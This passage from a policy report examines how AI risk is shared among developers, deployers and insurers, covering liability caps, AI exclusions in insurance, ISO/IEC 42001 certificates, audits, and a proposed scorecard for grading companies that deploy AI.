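A fault-based indemnity looks by far the best for the bank, but the amount it recovers depends on evidence. If poor logs let the bank prove only 20% of the fault, it would recover $6 million instead of $18 million. OpenAI's exception for gross negligence is even harder to use, because the customer has to prove much more than ordinary carelessness.

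A contract cannot change whom the regulator fines. The bank could ask the vendor to promise to reimburse it for a fine, but courts in many countries are reluctant to enforce such promises because a fine is meant to punish the company that broke the rules.

Liability caps have a justification beyond suppliers' bargaining power. A developer sells the same cheap service for millions of purposes and can't know which customers will use it for something dangerous. If it had to cover every loss, it would charge customers who summarise meetings for the risks created by customers who screen loans. The bank could also have prevented this loss by making the assistant look up the account's terms.

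But a cap based on fees has little to do with the harm a customer might suffer. Suppose the bank built its own loan screener, each application took 10,000 tokens, and the developer charged $5 per million tokens. Screening 10,000 applications a year would cost the bank $500. If the bank bought nothing else from the developer, $500 would also be the most it could recover from the developer for a year of wrong refusals.

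A cap can also remove the developer's reason to fix faults that only it can fix. In the earlier example of leaked documents, the developer could prevent $6 million of harm a year by spending $1 million. If its contracts capped its liability at $5,000 for each of the 100 banks, it would owe them at most $500,000 and save money by leaving the fault alone. The applicants haven't signed those contracts and could still sue the developer directly, but an indemnity might then require the banks to reimburse it.

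### Who can negotiate

OpenAI's agreement for US federal agencies, approved in April 2026, shows what a very large buyer can get. OpenAI dropped the requirement that the customer indemnify it, narrowed its own right to suspend the service, and promised a partial refund if it discontinues a service the agency has paid for. It also removed the liability cap for fraud and for death or injury caused by its negligence. Some of these changes reflect federal contract law more than bargaining power. The agreement kept the ordinary liability cap of 12 months' fees, and OpenAI still does not promise accurate outputs.

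A large bank might get a higher cap on the supplier's liability because its contract is big enough to justify negotiating. If the negotiation takes $40,000 of legal time, the supplier spends 2% of a $2 million contract, but twice what a small utility paying $20,000 a year brings in. The bank also has lawyers who know what to ask for, and it can credibly threaten to buy elsewhere. The utility will probably accept the standard terms online. The cap would then be $20,000, a year's fees, although one bad recommendation in the utility's control room could cost far more.

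Regulation can strengthen a customer's negotiating position. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms' contracts for critical technology services to include rights to inspect and audit the supplier. A European bank that relies on AI for such a service can therefore tell the supplier that it isn't allowed to sign standard terms that lack these rights.

Some responsibilities stay with a company whatever its contracts say. American banks remain responsible for regulated work they outsource, and Ofgem takes the same view of British energy companies. Under the EU AI Act, a bank can pay a vendor to monitor its loan-screening system, but the authorities will still hold the bank to its duties as a deployer. The EU's product liability directive also prevents manufacturers from using a contract to limit what they owe an injured person.

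### AI exclusions in business insurance

The bank could insure itself against some of the remaining $28 million. Suppose its professional liability insurance, which covers customers' financial losses from its mistakes, has a $5 million deductible and a $20 million limit. The insurer would pay $20 million and the bank $8 million. If the policy excluded losses from AI, the bank would bear the whole $28 million.

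Insurers gained a standard way to exclude some of these losses in January 2026, when new forms from ISO became available, according to Recamara (2026), in *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies*. ISO belongs to the data company Verisk and writes standard wording for American insurers, which choose whether to use it. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's summary of the three exclusions, all for general liability insurance:

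- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation, if they arise out of generative AI.
- CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage under the part of the policy that deals with a company's products and finished work.

None of the three exclusions would affect the bank's $28 million, because general liability insurance doesn't normally cover customers' purely financial losses. They would matter if the chat assistant falsely called a customer a fraudster, or if a utility's AI assistant gave bad repair advice and someone got hurt. A conventional load-forecasting model probably isn't generative AI, so the exclusions wouldn't affect a utility's cover for the model's mistakes. However, Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients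 probably aren’t covered for AI* that exclusions are also spreading through professional liability policies, and those could affect the bank directly.

Nobody seems to know exactly how common the exclusions are. In July, Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write them, told Jergler he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. A month later, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force. The headline of *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) refers to "thousands" of general liability policies. Even several thousand would be a small share of American business policies, but a company that hasn't read its renewal documents may not know that its policy has an exclusion.

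Before insurers added the exclusions, many policies may have covered AI without mentioning it. Alana McMullin, an insurance disputes lawyer, told Jergler that a traditional policy may cover a risk it doesn't explicitly exclude. Lam defends the exclusions by arguing that without them, an insurer might refuse to cover the customer at all. That is a fair point, particularly because a fault in one popular model could lead hundreds of policyholders to file claims in the same week.

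John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad AI exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" and called for more nuance, Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over what the new exclusions cover. Suppose a utility's engineer asks a chatbot to summarise a repair manual, the summary leaves out a step, and the engineer causes a gas explosion. The insurer could argue that the injuries arose out of generative AI, and the utility could answer that they arose out of an ordinary mistake by an engineer who should have read the manual.

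### Policies written for AI

Rosanes reported in August that no state-licensed insurer offered a product (known as an "admitted" product) to replace the cover that the exclusions remove. But the German reinsurer Munich Re has offered specialist insurance for the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering AI liability insurance backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London.

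A policy of this kind can pay out if a system performs much worse than it did when the insurer assessed it. For example, the insurer might test the bank's assistant on 1,000 questions about fees, find that it answers 95% correctly, and agree to cover losses if accuracy falls below 90%. This would suit the bank, because an unannounced model update could cause such a fall. But the bank would have to keep running the test, and it would have no cover for the 5% of answers that were wrong from the start.

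The start-up AIUC links insurance to certification. It wrote AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and offers cover after auditors have checked an agent against it. An audit like this gives a customer more evidence than a vendor's assurances do, but it mainly assesses the product. If a bank bought a certified loan screener, the certificate wouldn't show where the bank sets its threshold for refusing applications or whether anyone reads the ones that fall below it.

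### An insurer's questionnaire as a rating

An insurer deciding whether to cover the bank may ask about its AI inventory, testing, human review and past incidents. In some respects this assessment is better than the public ones, because the insurer loses money if it judges badly and can ask about details that the bank would never publish. The bank also has a strong reason to answer truthfully, because an insurer that discovers a false answer may refuse to pay. Companies seldom risk that much by exaggerating in a disclosure benchmark.

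The questionnaire has serious defects as a rating, however. The insurer keeps the answers and its opinion of them to itself, so neither a loan applicant nor another insurer can use them. It might not check the answers until there is a claim. An insurer can also ask fewer questions than its competitors to win customers.

An exclusion is even less informative. If an insurer adds CG 40 47 to every policy it sells, a bank gets the exclusion whether it tests its assistant every week or never. Like a bank's absence from the AI Safety Index, the exclusion is therefore not a failing grade.

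Premiums could reveal more if careful companies paid less. But in July McMullin still described an extra premium for AI risk as an option some insurers might choose instead of an exclusion. Insurers will also find it hard to learn from claims which precautions work. If careful banks had a 1% chance of a large AI claim each year and careless banks had a 2% chance, an insurer would need a year of records from about 2,300 banks of each kind to tell the two groups apart fairly reliably. That total of about 4,600 is more banks than the United States has. The insurer could combine several years of records, but by then the developers would have replaced the models.

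Insurers can act on judgement before they have good statistics. After heavy ransomware losses around 2020, many cyber insurers began to require customers to use multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login. An insurer could likewise refuse to cover a loan screener unless a loan officer reads every application that scores below 40. But it would have less reason to do so, because a ransomware victim nearly always notices the attack and files a claim, while most wrongly refused applicants never find out.

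## What a grade for deployers would have to measure

An insurer's questionnaire covers many of the right subjects, but the public never sees the answers. A public grade for deployers would need similar evidence and a rater free to publish its conclusions. The six parts below are the author's proposal, since no rater offers such a grade across industries.

| Part | Possible indicator | Source of evidence | How a firm could game it |
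|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | People a year who could lose money, health or a job through a decision that AI makes or shapes, and how long a mistake takes to reverse | Decision logs | Have an employee click "approve" and call the system advisory |
| Choice and testing of models | Share of serious uses that the firm has retested on its own cases since the model last changed | Dated test records with model versions | Test on easy cases |
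| Controls in use | Share of planted errors that reviewers catch; whether an agent can exceed its limits; minutes needed to stop the system | An auditor's tests | Warn the staff beforehand |
| Outcomes | Wrong decisions per 1,000; complaints upheld | A random sample of files; an ombudsman | Make it hard to complain |
| Remedy | Share of people harmed by a known error whom the firm finds and compensates within 90 days | Error logs and payment records | Define the error so narrowly that it affects one person |
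| Governance | Share of AI systems that the firm's register lists, with a named person who can stop each one | The register, compared with invoices and network records | Write policies that nobody follows |

The trick for lowering exposure would be hard to spot in documents. If loan officers see only the screener's score and agree with it 99% of the time, the score determines the outcome in practice. A rater should therefore count every decision in which the AI's output affects who gets a closer look.

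How often employees overrule the AI is a poor measure of controls, because a rate of 1% could mean that the screener is accurate or that nobody opens the files. An auditor can find out which by planting errors. Suppose the auditor slips 50 invented applications with wrong incomes into the officers' queue over several months, and the officers catch 40, or 80%. Allowing for chance, their true catch rate is probably between 67% and 89%. The auditor could also ask a test copy of the chat assistant for a $51 refund when its limit is $50, and time how long the bank takes to switch off automatic refusals on an ordinary working day.

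Outcomes matter most to customers but are the hardest to measure precisely. Checking 300 randomly chosen refusals at ten minutes each would take the auditor 50 hours. Finding three wrongful refusals would suggest a rate of 1%, but the true rate could be from about 0.2% to 2.9%. The grade could distinguish this bank from one that gets 10% of its refusals wrong, but not from one that gets 2% wrong.

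Complaint figures can also mislead, because they can make a bank that welcomes complaints look worse than one that discourages them. A bank that explains its refusals and invites complaints might receive 100 and uphold 30, while one that hides its complaint form might receive four and uphold none. A better indicator is how often an ombudsman reverses the bank's decisions on complaints. The rater could also phone some refused applicants and ask whether they knew they could complain.

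Remedy depends on whether the firm looks for other people harmed by the same error. After the translator's complaint, the bank in the example could correct her file and close the case, or it could also search its logs for every applicant whose income the screener had averaged and reopen their files.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Companies can already get an outside certificate for part of this. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning how an organisation assigns responsibility for AI, assesses its risks, keeps records and corrects problems. Private companies carry out the audits. Certification is voluntary and typically lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). ISO (2025) has also published a standard for the certifiers, meant to make their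 audits more consistent.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, like the Joint Commission's certificate for hospitals, attests to a process. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the ISO certificate doesn't show that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair.

The process may also cover only a small part of the company. Each certificate has a scope statement, which should give the company's role, its activities and their boundaries, according to the certifier ISOQAR's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Customer Guidance and Gap Analysis* (2025). One of the guide's sample statements covers a single platform for checking sales and marketing data, used only by certain managers. LRQA's *Certificate of Approval* (2025) for ANS, a company in Manchester, covers ANS's use of one product, Copilot, and the support, consulting and training ANS gives customers. LRQA says it accepts no liability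 to people who rely on the certificate without having a contract with LRQA.

According to the AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, a new company may qualify for certification before it is fully operational, and a single department can count as the certified organisation. The example bank could therefore certify its marketing department's writing assistant, leave out the loan screener, and truthfully advertise an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

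Customers often can't tell from a certificate announcement what the auditors examined. Two large Asian banks, Axis Bank and Bank Central Asia, announced certificates in early 2026. Neither Axis Bank's announcement (BSI's *Axis Bank is first FS institution globally to receive AI certification*, 2026) nor Bank Central Asia's (SGS's *Consumer Bank Becomes First in Indonesia to Receive ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, 2026) names an AI system. Workday (2025), which job applicants are suing over its screening software, didn't name a product when it announced its certificate. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, did list the four services that its certificate originally covered.

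A rater could still use the certificates if it gave credit only for the systems they cover. If a bank has ten serious uses of AI and its certificate covers three, it would get at most 30% of the marks available for certification. The other parts of the grade would need other evidence. *CORTEX* (2025) points out that ISO/IEC 42001 provides no way to score how much risk a particular system creates, and the AIQI Consortium knows of no widely adopted standard that fully deals with changes in performance when a company retrains or replaces a model. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) proposes a certificate that would add independently verified evidence that a system benefits the people it serves, which is close to what the outcomes part of the grade would measure.

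### Supplier checks in the US framework

The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers outside suppliers in more detail. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the relevant provisions. Under these provisions, an organisation should have policies for risks from third-party software and data (Govern 6), identify the risks of every component, including those it bought (Map 4), and manage those risks (Manage 3). It should also have a way to override or deactivate a system that doesn't perform as intended, and make someone responsible for doing so (Manage 2.4).

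A rater could turn these provisions into indicators for a bank with little rewording, because they apply regardless of who trained the model. But the framework has no official certificate comparable to the one for ISO/IEC 42001, as the think tank CEPA notes. A bank could also easily write a policy on suppliers or human oversight without following it, so the rater would have to ask what the bank has done, such as when it last deactivated a system and how long that took.

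Barrett and colleagues say an organisation should take on the risk management tasks for which it has enough information and ability, or substantially more than others in the supply chain. By this rule, the bank would test the screener on its own applicants' tax returns, and the developer would test whether the model can help someone build a weapon.

### Independent audits

Assessors would need access to the inside of a company to measure most of the indicators in the table. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits with this kind of access for the developers of the most capable models. Auditors would get secure access to confidential information, interview staff and check the company's claims about safety. The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company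 tells them. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception, but the third and fourth levels aren't feasible yet. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI and could gain business from audits.

Auditing a bank's use of AI should be easier in some respects than auditing a model developer, because the auditor wouldn't need the model's weights, only the decision logs, thresholds, complaint files and some time with the loan officers. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A deployer's grade should therefore state which model version the auditor tested, and the part of the grade based on testing should expire when the developer replaces that version.

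The terms of access matter as much as the access itself. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, studied twelve African evaluation projects and three international testing exercises. They found that evaluators who designed a test but didn't control its computers, data or model access were at most partly independent. If the bank selects the 300 refusals, runs the test and can veto publication, the auditor contributes only its name. A deployer's auditor would need to choose the files, publish at least a summary, and be able to return the next year even after a bad report.

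Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose financial ties, and want companies to use standard terms so that they can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They suggest a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees financial auditors in the US.

### A bank and a retailer on the same scorecard

The way a rater combines the six parts can reverse the ranking of two companies, as an invented example shows. Alder Bank uses AI to screen loan applications, but its officers read every refusal, and it retests the screener after each update. Bramble, a clothing retailer, uses AI only to draft product descriptions and has no controls on it. Bramble earns only a few points for testing, remedy and governance, because it chose a well-known product, runs an ordinary returns desk and has a manager who signs software contracts. The best score on every part is 100, so 100 for exposure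 means that AI makes no serious decisions.

| Part | Alder Bank | Bramble | Equal weights | Harm-focused weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 10 | 100 | 1/6 | 30% |
| Choice and testing of models | 80 | 10 | 1/6 | 7.5% |
| Controls in use | 90 | 0 | 1/6 | 7.5% |
| Outcomes | 70 | 100 | 1/6 | 40% |
| Remedy | 80 | 10 | 1/6 | 7.5% |
| Governance | 90 | 20 | 1/6 | 7.5% |
| **Total with equal weights** | **70** | **40** | | |
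| **Total with harm-focused weights** | **56.5** | **73** | | |

With equal weights, Alder ranks first by a wide margin. A rater who cares mainly about potential and actual harm would rank Bramble first. Under that rater's weights, a bank with full marks on everything except exposure would score 73, the same as a retailer with no controls.

The rater could instead leave exposure out of the total and use it to set the minimum scores a company needs. Suppose a company with high exposure needs at least 80 on each of the other five parts, while a company with trivial exposure needs 80 on outcomes and has no minimum on the other four. Alder meets all its minimums except the one for outcomes, while Bramble meets its only minimum, so Bramble ranks higher. If the rater ignored exposure entirely and averaged the other five parts, Alder would lead 82 to 28.

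Setting the standard by exposure seems the best of these methods. Bramble has no good reason to build elaborate controls around product descriptions, and a bank shouldn't lose marks for lending money. If Bramble began to screen job applicants with AI, it would face the higher standards and immediately fail on testing, controls, remedy and governance. The rater would still have to defend its cut-offs, because Alder would meet every standard if the outcomes cut-off were 70. The rater should also print the exposure level beside the grade, so that nobody takes Bramble's pass to mean it could run a loan screener safely.

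### What sustainability ratings show about disagreement

Raters have scored companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance since the 1980s, and they still disagree widely. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six raters' scores for 924 companies. The average correlation between raters was 0.54, where 1 means that two sets of ratings move together perfectly, and pairs ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. For credit ratings, the figure is 0.99. Agreement was lowest on governance, at 0.30, which suggests that raters of companies' AI governance may also struggle to agree.

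To find out why, Berg and colleagues sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories. Differences in weights explained 6% of the disagreement. Differences in scope, meaning which subjects a rater covers, explained 38%, and differences in measurement explained 56%. One rater might measure labour practices by staff turnover, for example, and another by the number of employee lawsuits.

Weights mattered much more for Alder and Bramble because they are deliberately extreme examples. For two similar banks, measurement would probably be the bigger problem. One rater could give a bank 90 for controls because its policy requires human review, while another gives it 45 because its officers caught 45% of the planted errors. Publishing the weights wouldn't resolve this difference. The raters would have to agree on what counts as a working control, or at least tell readers exactly what they tested.

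Berg and colleagues also found that a rater who scores a company well in one category tends to score it well in others. This "rater effect" explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. It may arise because each analyst covers whole companies and forms a general impression of them. A rater of deployers could reduce the effect by having one team test controls at every bank and another team review remedies without seeing the first team's results.

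ESG raters also disagree because many of them compare a company with others in its industry, but they define the industries differently. One rater classifies British American Tobacco as a food and beverage company, and another classifies it as a tobacco company. Using a simulation that minimised differences in measurement, *Peer Groups Matter* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2026) estimates that such choices account for about 30% of the disagreement between raters at the industry level. Grading deployers against fixed standards would avoid most of this problem, because a bank's grade wouldn't depend on which other companies the rater put in its group.

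Disagreement between raters can also be useful. If one rater specialises in testing controls and another in complaints, their grades will differ and readers will learn more from the two together. Azarmsa and Shapiro argue on these grounds in *The Market for ESG Ratings* that regulators shouldn't try to make raters agree. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) also oppose standardising ESG ratings, because they think it would lock in an imperfect measure that companies can manipulate. These are good reasons to have several raters grade deployers and publish their methods, but they don't excuse two raters who claim to measure the same control and reach opposite results.

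A rater's owners can influence its scores too. HKU Business School's *The Determinants of ESG Ratings* describes a study in which a rater gave higher ratings to companies with which it shared owners. The study covered only one rater in the market's early years, but a rater of deployers should still disclose its owners and clients.

### Whether to include the developer's grade

Choosing a model is one of the deployer's most important decisions, but including the developer's grade in the deployer's would reward that choice even if the deployer did no more checking of its own. Suppose the developer's result in the AI Safety Index made up 20% of the total. A bank that switched from Mistral (0.33 out of 4) to Anthropic (2.66) would gain almost half a grade point (20% of 2.33) without testing the new model or reading any more refusals.

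Much of the developer's grade also has little to do with lending. Wang, Huang and colleagues ran into a similar problem in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which scored 16 companies on their promises to the US government. The average score for protecting model weights was only 17%, partly because the same promise applied to companies that mostly don't train models. Wang and colleagues recommend writing each commitment for a specific layer of the supply chain.

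Certifiers already assess deployers separately from the companies that supply their AI. A company that builds on Amazon's certified services is "not automatically certified by association", according to AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*.

The rater should print the developer's grade next to the deployer's but leave it out of the deployer's total. The part on choosing and testing models would then cover whether the bank had read the developer's published tests, compared alternatives and dealt with the weaknesses it found. A bank would lose marks for giving an AI agent access to customers' accounts despite published evidence that the underlying model was easy to manipulate.

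### Objections to rating deployers

There are far too many deployers to audit them all. Random sampling would help, as it does with tax audits. Suppose a country has 4,000 banks and a rater audits 200 of them at random each year. If 30% of those fail, the share of all banks that would fail is probably between 24% and 36%, which is precise enough to show whether the industry has a problem. Each bank would also have about a 23% chance of an audit within five years, so it would have some reason to prepare. But most banks would still have no grade, so a loan applicant would usually learn about the industry rather than her own bank. Raters could also audit the largest banks every year, since those banks make the most decisions.

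Another objection is that hospitals and banks have too little in common to be graded on one scale. Separate grades for each sector would fix much of this, and NIST is already writing a version of its framework for critical infrastructure such as energy and water, according to ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Grading each kind of use would be better still. A retailer that offers store credit would then face the same lending standards as a bank, and raters wouldn't have to decide which industry it belongs to.

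Companies' complaint that audits would expose them to lawsuits is stronger. If the example bank published an audit showing that its screener misread 100 applications a year, lawyers for refused applicants would quote it in court, while a bank that never checked would have no audit to hand over. Lawmakers could protect the audit report from use in lawsuits but leave the underlying records available. US law does something similar for hospitals. Most courts can't use the error reports that hospitals send to patient safety organisations, but patients can still obtain their medical records. If the protection covered underlying records too, a bank could hide the translator's file by attaching it to an audit. Brundage and colleagues also propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, but that wouldn't protect the bank.

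Banks could fairly object that examiners already do this work. A second team asking for the same logs would cost money, and the rater couldn't save time by reading the examiners' findings, because those are confidential. The supervisor and the rater could at least agree on a common set of test files and let the bank submit one set of results to both. This objection is much weaker for a retailer that screens job applicants with AI or a hospital that uses an unregulated scheduling model, because no examiner routinely checks either. Raters with a small budget could do the most good by starting with companies like these.
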